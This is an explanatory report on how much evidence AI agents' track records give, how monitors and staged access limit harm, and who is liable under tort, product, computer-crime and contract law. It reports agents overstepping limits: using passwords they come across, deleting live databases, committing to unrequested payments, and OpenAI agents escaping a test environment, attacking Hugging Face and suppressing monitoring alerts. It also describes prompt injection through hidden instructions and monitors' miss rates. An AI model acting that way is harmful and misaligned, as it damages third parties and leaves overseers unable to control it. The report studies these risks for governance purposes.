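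The amount of use is also harder to define for agents than for cars. Miles are a standard unit, but a "task" can mean two commands or two hundred. There is no equivalent of police crash reports for engineers who delete live databases, so a company can't easily compare its agent with people. It could set a fixed target instead. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

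A car can injure only the people in or near it, but PocketOS's agent disrupted many rental firms with one command. Rescorla recommends planning as if the model were malicious, in which case the damage it can do depends mainly on the powers it has. This assumption is pessimistic for an ordinary office tool, but the deployer can control those powers without knowing how often the model fails.

Far more people would like to trick an agent that reads email and can send money than to make a robotaxi crash. Rescorla argues that any input from a third party makes an agent's behaviour untrustworthy, because an attacker can hide instructions in it. An agent's record on thirty thousand harmless emails is weak evidence of how it will handle one written by an attacker. Casper and Mindermann cite work in which US standards officials found that defences can withstand every attack tested so far and still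 fail against a new one.

The usual arithmetic also treats failures as independent. Waymo's aren't fully independent, because its cars share software. The problem is bigger when thousands of companies run the same model, because a single flaw can affect all of them at once. A clean record is also weaker evidence when tasks are alike. If 30,000 tasks are 300 jobs repeated a hundred times each, completing them all without a failure may be little better evidence of reliability than passing 300 tests.

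Finally, Waymo builds the system, runs the cars and collects the evidence. With an agent, several companies usually share that work, and Casper and Mindermann conclude that no single company can ensure the agent is reliable. The model's developer may see failures across many customers but not the harm they cause, while a deployer sees the harm only from failures in its own deployment.

### Thirty thousand audited tasks

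Suppose a retailer wants an agent to issue refunds unmonitored, but only with 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the retailer would need to audit about 30,000 tasks and find no serious failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems trained by trial and error, applies the same reasoning to a much looser target. For 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, only 45 runs without a failure are needed.

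One failure would raise the retailer's target from 30,000 tasks to about 47,000, and two would raise it to about 63,000. Even a good agent could easily fail once. If its true failure rate were 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed rate, it would have only a 37% chance of completing the first 30,000 tasks without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 585,000.

If the developer replaces the model every two months, the retailer would have to audit 500 tasks a day just to finish on the day the model changes, and each audit would have to be good enough to catch a serious failure. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours of work a day, or five full-time jobs. If the auditors noticed only half of the serious failures, the retailer would need to audit 60,000 tasks.

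A large retailer might manage this by checking refunds automatically against its order records. The dental-software firm couldn't, because if it cleaned its database once a week, 30,000 jobs would take almost 580 years.

Small firms could rely on a record pooled across all of an agent's users, which might quickly reach 30,000 tasks. But other firms have different passwords, backups and data, so the pooled record may not apply to a given firm. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that combining two sound studies doesn't necessarily give a sound conclusion about deployment, because the second may concern a different system or different conditions. He cites legal-research companies that advertised their tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

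### Does a new version inherit the old one's record?

Restarting the count at zero with each new model may be too strict. Developers usually replace a model with one that does better on average, so the old record is still some evidence. But the new model can fail at things its predecessor did well.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how often this happens by comparing old and new versions of five publicly available models. Every update improved average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The old model's confidence in its answers did little or nothing to predict these failures. The largest model had 9 billion parameters,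 which is small by current standards, so the rates may be quite different for the models behind commercial agents. Still, a rise in average accuracy doesn't guarantee that an updated agent can do every job a firm already relies on it for.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) proposes a stricter test. An update is compatible with a user's trust only if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. By this standard, a model that gains ten abilities and loses one can be a bad replacement if the user had stopped checking the one it lost.

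After an update, a model seems especially likely to stop meeting expectations that users never stated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Performance was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% when the prompt left a requirement unstated. The examples are mild, such as answers that became harder to skim. But people leave the most obvious things unsaid, and the dental firm's engineer would probably never think to write "don't use this password on the live database".

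Behaviour can also change without a new version number. In a small manual trial reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change. Ordinary randomness could explain the result equally well, and a customer would have trouble telling which was the cause.

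A deployer can recover some of the old record's value by rerunning old tasks. It could save the 30,000 refund requests, run them through the new model in a sealed copy of the system, and audit only the cases where the two versions disagree. That might take days instead of two months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison and a way to switch back to the old version. But the audit would miss any mistake both versions make, and saved conversations can't show how a customer would have replied to something the new model wrote.

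According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a new release can quickly make results on accuracy or refusals out of date, while findings about people and workflows may last longer. Anthropic's finding that most testers approved a dangerous command is about people, so it will probably still hold after the model used in the test is replaced.

Limits on an AI system can last longest when they don't depend on the model. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops this idea for AI systems that run statistical analyses. If the system can choose only among analyses that its operators have already validated in every combination, the operators can swap the model without collecting new evidence, though they need new evidence if they give the system a new kind of input. Few agents work under such tight rules, but the same reasoning supports first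 limiting what an agent can do, then measuring how well it does it.

### What can stand in for a long record

The most useful substitute is the ability to undo an action. If an agent archives the wrong invoice every week but the firm can restore it, the mistakes are a nuisance, and the firm learns something from each one. But the firm may be unable to undo a mistake if the same agent can delete the backups, and it can't take back leaked medical records. Undoing an action also does little for people harmed in the meantime, such as the customers who arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's clients.

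A spending limit works best if it rises as the agent completes more tasks without error. Suppose the retailer will accept an expected loss of ten cents per refund. By the rule of three, after n error-free refunds, the most it should risk on the next one is $0.10 × n/3, which is $100 after 3,000 refunds and $1,000 after 30,000. This calculation covers only the losses the retailer counts. It also doesn't cap total losses, because a faulty update could repeat the same $100 mistake in a thousand refunds in one morning.

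Staged access applies this idea to permissions. An agent might start by drafting refunds, then issue small ones, and later issue large ones. Salako and Muhammad cite similar work on self-driving cars, in which each period of safe driving justifies a limited further period. Casper and Mindermann, who think approval should never be a one-time decision, report that Amazon Web Services recommends that agents also lose autonomy automatically after a security problem. Staged access is weakest when permissions expand, because success with small refunds may not predict success with large ones, which attract more fraud.

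A second AI system that checks each action can, in theory, greatly reduce harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor missed 11% of harmful actions. If an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor with that miss rate fails independently of the agent, harm gets through about 1.1 times in 10,000 tasks, which is close to the retailer's target. But the two may fail together, as Shavit and colleagues warn. In the worst case, the monitor misses all the agent's harmful actions and the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Finding out which rate is closer to the truth requires testing the two systems together.

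A certificate of an AI agent's reliability can be precise without being very useful. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a certificate that guarantees how often a set of an agent's likely answers will include an acceptable one. With 500 test questions, the guarantee is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. That is impressive for a question-answering tool, but twenty times too coarse for a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The certificate also treats all unacceptable answers alike, regardless of how much harm they cause.

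Engineers already have a way to make up for a shortage of evidence, which is to add a simple safeguard that is easier to check. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a subsystem that only brings a car to a safe stop can be simple, avoid machine learning and go through conventional checks. Engineers can then combine confidence in that subsystem with evidence from the road. For an agent, the equivalent might be a read-only password or a payment limit that the bank enforces. A ten-person firm can check either in an afternoon, which makes them better grounds for leaving the agent unmonitored than a few hundred successful runs.

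### Code, customer service, purchases and medicine

Of these four kinds of work, routine customer service is most like driving, because the tasks are repetitive, a company handles many of them, and it can check a refund against an order. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on airline customer service over 24 months of model releases, but hardly any on general tasks. They suggest that structured work may make consistent behaviour easier. However, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, and customers have a reason to talk an agent into a refund. The test also used only 26 airline tasks, because the other 24 in the original set contained errors. Even if an agent completed five runs of each task without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 2%.

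Code is easier to check and undo than most work, because programmers can run it and restore earlier versions. But coding jobs vary widely, and agents often get access to far more than the files they need. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread despite their unreliability because people review the output before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. Their explanation applies less as companies cut back on human review.

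When an AI agent shops online, the buyer will usually notice if the wrong thing arrives, and a spending limit and returns policy cap most losses. However, sellers write the pages the agent reads, and some will try to steer it. The buyer may also never discover that the agent overlooked a cheaper offer.

Medicine is the hardest of the four. A patient can get worse after good treatment or recover after bad treatment, so a single outcome often doesn't reveal a mistake. Some harm appears years later and is irreversible. An agent that books appointments could build a useful record fairly quickly, but one that prescribes drugs would need much longer, and spending caps and backups would do little to protect patients in the meantime.

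### Do people wait for a record?

Many people let AI agents act without their approval before seeing much of a track record. New users of Claude Code ran about a fifth of their sessions on full auto-approval, when they could have had little experience of their own to go on. Experienced users used auto-approval more, which could reflect earned trust, but even 750 sessions without a serious accident would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 250 sessions, assuming the model and the work stayed the same. Some of these users no doubt had backups or worked in sealed environments, and so had less need of a track record.

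Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But such worry doesn't necessarily make people cautious. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even when they had little experience with the agent to justify doing so.

Trust can also spread from one task to another because of how the software works. Someone who switches on auto-approval after fifty successful formatting jobs may leave it on for a database job without deciding that the agent is good with databases. Rules that permit only particular commands reduce this risk. Usage figures can't show how much of the spread is deliberate. A better test would give some users a long run of successes on easy work, then compare how closely they and newcomers check the same risky task.

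Agents could help by indicating when they are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on general tasks they have hardly improved at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. A user may therefore know that an agent is right 80% of the time without knowing which answers to check.

How far trust should fall after an error depends on the agent's record and the cause of the error. One failure after 3,000 successful tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Giving up the agent would be an overreaction if the failure did little harm and nothing else had changed. If the failure came just after an update, most of those 3,000 tasks were done by a different model, and the user should trust the agent much less. SaaStr became more cautious after an agent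 deleted its database, but one company's reaction to a public failure is poor evidence of how people react to the smaller errors that agents make every day.

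## Who is liable in tort when an AI agent causes harm?

Tort law covers harm between people who may have no contract with each other, so people have to rely on it when a stranger's AI agent damages something of theirs. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main ways to seek redress for now, because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly have to work out how older rules would apply.

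Suppose the dental-software firm's agent is clearing duplicates and finds a login that one clinic saved in a note. The login opens the order system of a laboratory that makes dental crowns. The agent mistakes the laboratory's orders for duplicates and merges hundreds of them. The laboratory spends $30,000 rebuilding its records and loses $90,000 in cancelled work. It has no contract with the firm, the maker of the coding agent or the developer of the model.

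### What reasonable care would have required

To win a negligence claim, the laboratory must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the defendant should have foreseen.

US courts often judge reasonable care with a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose the firm's agent has a 1 in 500 chance each year of doing $120,000 of damage to an outsider. The expected harm is $240 a year. If an engineer could block the agent from outside systems for $100, the firm would be careless not to do it. Paying someone to watch every command might cost $20,000 a year, which the firm could reasonably refuse to spend. Monitoring would prevent more expected harm if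 it also protected clinics and patients, but a firm that could reasonably leave an agent unmonitored can still be careless for leaving it unrestricted.

Without testing, nobody knows how likely the agent is to fail. Twenty clean rehearsals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the firm would struggle to defend an estimate of 1 in 500. The laboratory could also argue that more testing was a cheap precaution. But the laboratory has to prove its case, and Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that victims know far less about a system's performance than its developers and users do. If the laboratory sues, it gains the right to demand any test results and logs that exist.

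Herbosch thinks users should bear more responsibility the better they can understand the risk. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should not be able to make its developer pay all the damages. The dental firm is somewhere in between, because it knew which password it had given the agent, but only the developers could have known how often the agent looks for others. A US jury can divide the blame between the firm and the developers, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and its driver.

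If everyone took reasonable care and the agent merged the orders anyway, the laboratory would recover no damages for negligence. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties.

### The dispute over foreseeability

The firm could say that nobody could have predicted that its agent would pick up a clinic's login and merge a laboratory's orders. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that a developer can't predict which mistake a model will make with a new input, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will choose. If neither could foresee how the harm would happen, foreseeability becomes, in Yao's view, a fiction that courts apply after the event. The think tank interface also finds it hard to say who should be held responsible, or whether anyone should, when neither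 developer nor user could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

The answer depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. Hardly anyone could have foreseen the merged crown orders. But after PocketOS, a company could easily foresee that an agent might use a password it came across and destroy data. US courts generally require a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, which favours the laboratory. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, similarly argues that developers who can't predict every output are still responsible for known kinds of failure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. Yao accepts that a broad description helps to establish a duty of care, but doubts that courts can use it to divide the blame among several companies.

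*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, argues that AI systems are opaque because developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so developers shouldn't benefit when a harm is hard to predict. It proposes that judges recognise a duty of care across whole categories of cases, and examine foreseeability in detail only when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. The argument is weaker against a ten-person firm that had no say in how the model works. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would help the dental patient but not the laboratory.

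Testing can hurt a developer's defence, because a developer whose tests show that its agent uses passwords it comes across can't later call that behaviour unforeseeable. A developer that ran no tests can say it didn't know, but a court will ask what a reasonable company would have found out. Ignorance is therefore a weaker defence for a common failure that cheap tests would have revealed than for a rare one. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

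California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability and causation, or blame someone else. The dental firm could argue in a California court that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and it might use much of the same evidence it would have used to show that the agent acted on its own.

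### Whether more care would have prevented the harm

Suppose the laboratory blames the firm for switching off approvals. US courts usually ask whether the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The firm could therefore defend itself with evidence that human oversight works badly. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so the firm could argue that an approval prompt would probably not have prevented the harm.

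The laboratory would have a stronger complaint that the firm had no AI monitor, since Anthropic's blocked 89% of the same commands. A monitor might have blocked a smaller share of commands like the firm's, because merging duplicate orders looks more innocent than the commands in the experiment. The laboratory could avoid most of this uncertainty by complaining that the firm let the agent connect to outside systems, because without that access the agent couldn't have reached the laboratory.

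Herbosch suggests applying a rule from medical malpractice. When it is unclear whether a doctor's mistake changed the outcome, some courts award compensation for the lost chance of avoiding the harm. If an approval prompt had a 13.6% chance of saving the laboratory's records, the firm would owe 13.6% of $120,000, or about $16,000, instead of nothing. Some US states reject this rule, and those that accept it mostly confine it to medical cases.

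In 2022, the European Commission proposed a different solution, an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### When the loss is only money

The firm may owe the laboratory nothing even if its carelessness caused the harm. Under the economic-loss rule, US courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

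A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 shows how harsh the rule can be. The leak lasted for months, thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost their customers. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income in negligence, because their claims involved no personal injury or property damage. One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread without an obvious end, in this case from the businesses to their suppliers and then to the suppliers' own suppliers.

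The laboratory's claim may therefore depend on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. If it does, the laboratory can seek the $30,000 it spent on repairs and probably the $90,000 in lost work that followed; otherwise it may get nothing. US courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed on this question. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a computer system's lost programming was physical damage, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data isn't tangible property. Neither ruling settles how a court would decide a negligence claim.

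Courts make exceptions where the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant, for example because the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant. A laboratory that the firm had never heard of is unlikely to qualify. Careless advice is another exception, and a claim against Air Canada over its chatbot succeeded on that basis in 2024.

The rule matters more for AI agents than for driverless cars. A car that hits someone causes physical harm, whereas much of agents' work involves records, payments and bookings. A traveller who paid for a taxi because PocketOS had lost her car booking would probably have no negligence claim, however little testing PocketOS had done. The dental patient would have a stronger claim, because the missing schedule contributed to a physical injury.

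### Is the agent a defective product?

A product liability claim would let the laboratory sue the developers without always having to prove carelessness. But US courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, and many have treated software as a service.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* suggests that this may be changing. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. At that early stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury or appeals court decided the question. The laboratory's claim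 might be easier in one respect, because a coding agent causes damage by acting on a computer system rather than by expressing an idea.

The laboratory would then have to show that the product was defective. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and its maker is liable even if it took every care. In most states, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer, so a design claim is close to a negligence claim. Herbosch explains that courts would usually treat an AI system's harmful outputs as a design matter, because they come from training and not from a faulty part. He would instead treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, so that developers would be strictly liable for it. This would stretch the category, because every copy of a model comes from the same training data, whereas a faulty brake differs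 from the others on its production line. A court would also have to decide what the data should have contained.

To support a design claim, the laboratory could point to safeguards that other companies already use, such as an AI monitor or a block on passwords that the user didn't supply. Federal evidence rules generally bar a claimant from using a company's repairs after an accident to prove that the original design was defective, so in a case like PocketOS's, Railway's later decision to delay deletions made by software would be hard to use against it. But Railway had already delayed deletions made through its website, and a claimant could use that earlier safeguard to show that a safer design was practical.

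Developers also have to warn users about risks that aren't obvious. The coding agent's maker might say that it told customers to limit access and review important changes. Herbosch notes that complex systems are hard to explain, so a warning may not convey the risk well. The laboratory could also argue that it never received the warning, and that a design isn't safe if it relies on people reading prompts that the maker knows they don't read. A court would still have to decide whether data is property, because the economic-loss rule limits product claims too.

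Herbosch concludes that targeted changes would be enough for today's agents. In the longer article *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), he criticises other scholars for assuming that AI is too unusual for ordinary tort law. By contrast, *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* argues that existing product liability can't deal adequately with the problems of powerful agents such as OpenClaw, which can misunderstand users, obey hidden instructions or turn one failure into several. Herbosch's comparison with medicine is persuasive on causation, since courts handled uncertain outcomes long before AI. But he also accepts that present law doesn't give developers enough reason to make AI safe. His argument gives good grounds for not starting again, but much weaker support for the view that the laboratory would win today.

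### Europe's new rules on software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market by then, but a substantially modified product can count as new. An agent whose developer keeps replacing the model may therefore come under the new rules fairly soon.

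A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules give victims some of the help the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given them, but they don't apply to a deployer that merely uses an agent.

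A developer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence for some products. The defence doesn't cover a defect that the developer missed only because it didn't test.

None of this would help the laboratory, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover the corruption of data used for professional purposes. If the agent had corrupted a student's family photographs instead, the student could claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may leave out some versions of OpenClaw.

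EU directives no longer bind Britain. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI under the law of England and Wales. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in Solicitors Journal, reports the statement's finding that contract and negligence law may deal with many cases involving agents but need adapting. English courts also generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the laboratory would face much the same obstacle in England.

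### Can a firm answer for an AI agent as it does for an employee?

If the engineer wasn't careless, the laboratory might argue that the firm should be liable for the AI agent's actions as it would have been for hers. This argument is hard to win in the US, where a legal agent must be a person or an organisation that agrees to act for someone else. Courts have generally treated software as a tool of whoever uses it.

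Courts can still apply agency law to the company behind the software. Derek Mobley says screening tools made by Workday, which sells personnel software, rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, and the case rests on discrimination statutes, not tort.

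Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers agency law a useful framework for AI agents. Yao uses it to propose how to divide liability, without claiming that an AI system is a person. If someone controls every step, the agent is only a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. Yao calls it collaborative planning when someone sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, and autonomous drift when the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

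A court would use the agent's log to classify the step that caused the harm. It would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps led from that goal to the harm, and whether the agent had stayed within its permissions. It would also ask whether the agent had taken a high-risk action, such as one affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation.

The engineer told the agent to remove duplicates, and pursuing that goal led it to the laboratory's orders. Yao would therefore treat the accident as collaborative planning, even though the agent went beyond its permissions. Yao would then apply the control test, under which someone who controls how a worker does a job is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who asks only for a result has hired an independent contractor and usually isn't liable. Because the engineer asked only for a result, Yao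 would put liability on the developer or deployer that gave the agent such broad powers, and that could still include the dental firm.

If the log showed no connection between removing duplicates and the laboratory, Yao would compare the agent to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the employer's business for their own purposes. Employers aren't liable for harm an employee causes on a frolic. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for designing an agent that could depart from its task in this way.

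In one real case Yao discusses, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's view, a request to arrange meetings doesn't authorise a payment that large, and a developer or deployer that set no spending limit may be liable.

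Under the control test, a user could reduce her liability by watching an agent less. An engineer who approves every command controls how the agent works and looks like an employer, while one who leaves it unmonitored looks like someone who hired a contractor. Yao partly avoids this problem by saying that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may bear more of the blame. Ordinary tort law also addresses it, because people who hire a contractor without checking that it is competent can be liable for their own carelessness. Giving an agent a job that nobody has tested it on is a bit like hiring a contractor without that check.

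The comparison with a frolic is weaker, because an AI agent has no private business to pursue. A court would have to work out the agent's aim from its log, and the PocketOS incident showed that an agent's own explanation can prove little. Yao wants developers or deployers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and courts to hold missing logs against the company that should have kept them.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require developers' agents to ask before taking high-risk actions, show how certain they are, check during long jobs that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep proper logs. Judges and juries could check for these features without understanding how the model works. But they could be too easily satisfied by a confirmation prompt that users approve without reading. Yao accepts that users may get used to the prompts, and hasn't yet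 compared the framework with how courts decide real cases.

### Computer-crime laws

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime and lets some victims sue. The laboratory's obvious claim under the Act would require that someone intentionally accessed its computer without authorisation, and it isn't clear that anyone did.

In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered for the first time whether AI agents can legally access online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com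 Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court held that the user was probably the one who had accessed Amazon, with the help of the assistant, which the court called "a tool, not a person". It found that Amazon's claim under California's similar law was likely to fail for the same reason. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court, which hasn't yet decided who wins.

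The law firm Cooley thinks the decision may give developers some protection (*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). In the laboratory's case, the maker of the coding agent could argue that the engineer, not the maker, accessed the system. The engineer could argue that she didn't access it intentionally because she didn't know it existed. Lack of monitoring helps her defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the less she watched, the harder it is to show what she intended.

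That advantage could disappear once the laboratory complained. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable because it kept causing messages to go out through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Perplexity ruling might also be less useful to a developer whose agent runs on the developer's own servers and connects to other companies' systems from there. But the laboratory couldn't use the Act to sue over poor testing alone, because the Act excludes claims for negligent software design. A bill that two senators announced in October 2026 would expand liability for agents that hack, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

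### State lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No customer had asked them to do anything, so OpenAI can't argue, as Perplexity did, that its agents were acting for a user. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance (conduct that harms a community or many people).

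Lack of monitoring is central to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would make it hard to call this one unforeseeable. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and says it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

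Some of the allegations come from OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's statement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A company that looks for failures and publishes them gives its opponents evidence that a more secretive company would withhold.

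At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida says its suit was the first by a state. The suit alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. These suits are mainly about what a chatbot told people, so they may be of little help in judging who is liable when an agent damages a stranger's data.

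California doesn't have to show that the attack damaged its own property, because it is seeking a court order, civil penalties and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on its claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count the violations very differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably cost the company far more.

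## How do contracts move the loss between developers, deployers and users?

The laboratory had no contract with anyone involved, so it had to rely on tort law. The dental firm had a contract with the coding agent's maker because it accepted the terms of service when it signed up. Those terms largely determine how much of its own loss the firm can recover from the maker. The maker had also accepted the terms of the company that trained the model.

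### What the standard terms require

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" as things the service does on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software or processing data, and make the user responsible for "all Actions". The clause makes no exception for actions that the user didn't ask for or approve, so users have the same responsibility whether they check every command or leave the system unmonitored.

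Business terms can go further. In November 2026, Dickinson Wright reported that one big AI provider's updated terms made business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider is almost certainly Meta, whose updated Commercial Terms used the same words. Under the clause, quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with" Meta's AI features and the resulting content.

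The clause never took effect, because Meta paused the new terms on 5 November, four days before Dickinson Wright's article appeared. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026), the terms still in force make advertisers solely responsible for judging whether AI-generated content is correct and suitable, but only when they use or post it. The paused clause would also have covered changes the AI features made themselves, including features Meta had switched on automatically. So a business could have been responsible for an advertisement it had never seen, although Meta says advertisers can turn individual features off.

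Publishers, a court in Oslo and Britain's competition regulator had all challenged Meta's new business terms before Meta paused them. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (2026) describes a dispute about Meta's plan to collect content from businesses' websites, so the pause doesn't show that customers can make developers accept more responsibility for AI mistakes.

Developers also disclaim most promises about quality. Anthropic offers US consumers its services "as is" and disclaims accuracy, reliability and fitness for a particular purpose. It warns that actions may contain errors and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. That advice is reasonable for answers, which users can check before using them, but an agent may already have deleted data by the time a user can check its action.

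Anthropic caps its total liability to a US consumer at the greater of $100 and what the user paid over the previous six months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. Meta's cap for businesses is the greater of $100 and the past twelve months' payments, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 used the same formula as Meta's.

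Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for business products in beta or preview at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Anthropic also doesn't have to indemnify customers for using them. These products usually have the shortest track records, so Anthropic owes customers the least for the products whose failure rates are hardest for them to judge.

Customers often have to indemnify the developer too. Anthropic's US consumers promise to cover losses and legal fees arising from their use of its services or from Claude's actions. Its business customers promise to cover only third-party claims about the data they supply or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*. On paper, a freelancer with a personal plan therefore promises Anthropic more than a bank does. Anthropic and OpenAI also indemnify business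 customers, but mainly against copyright claims, so this wouldn't help with a deleted database.

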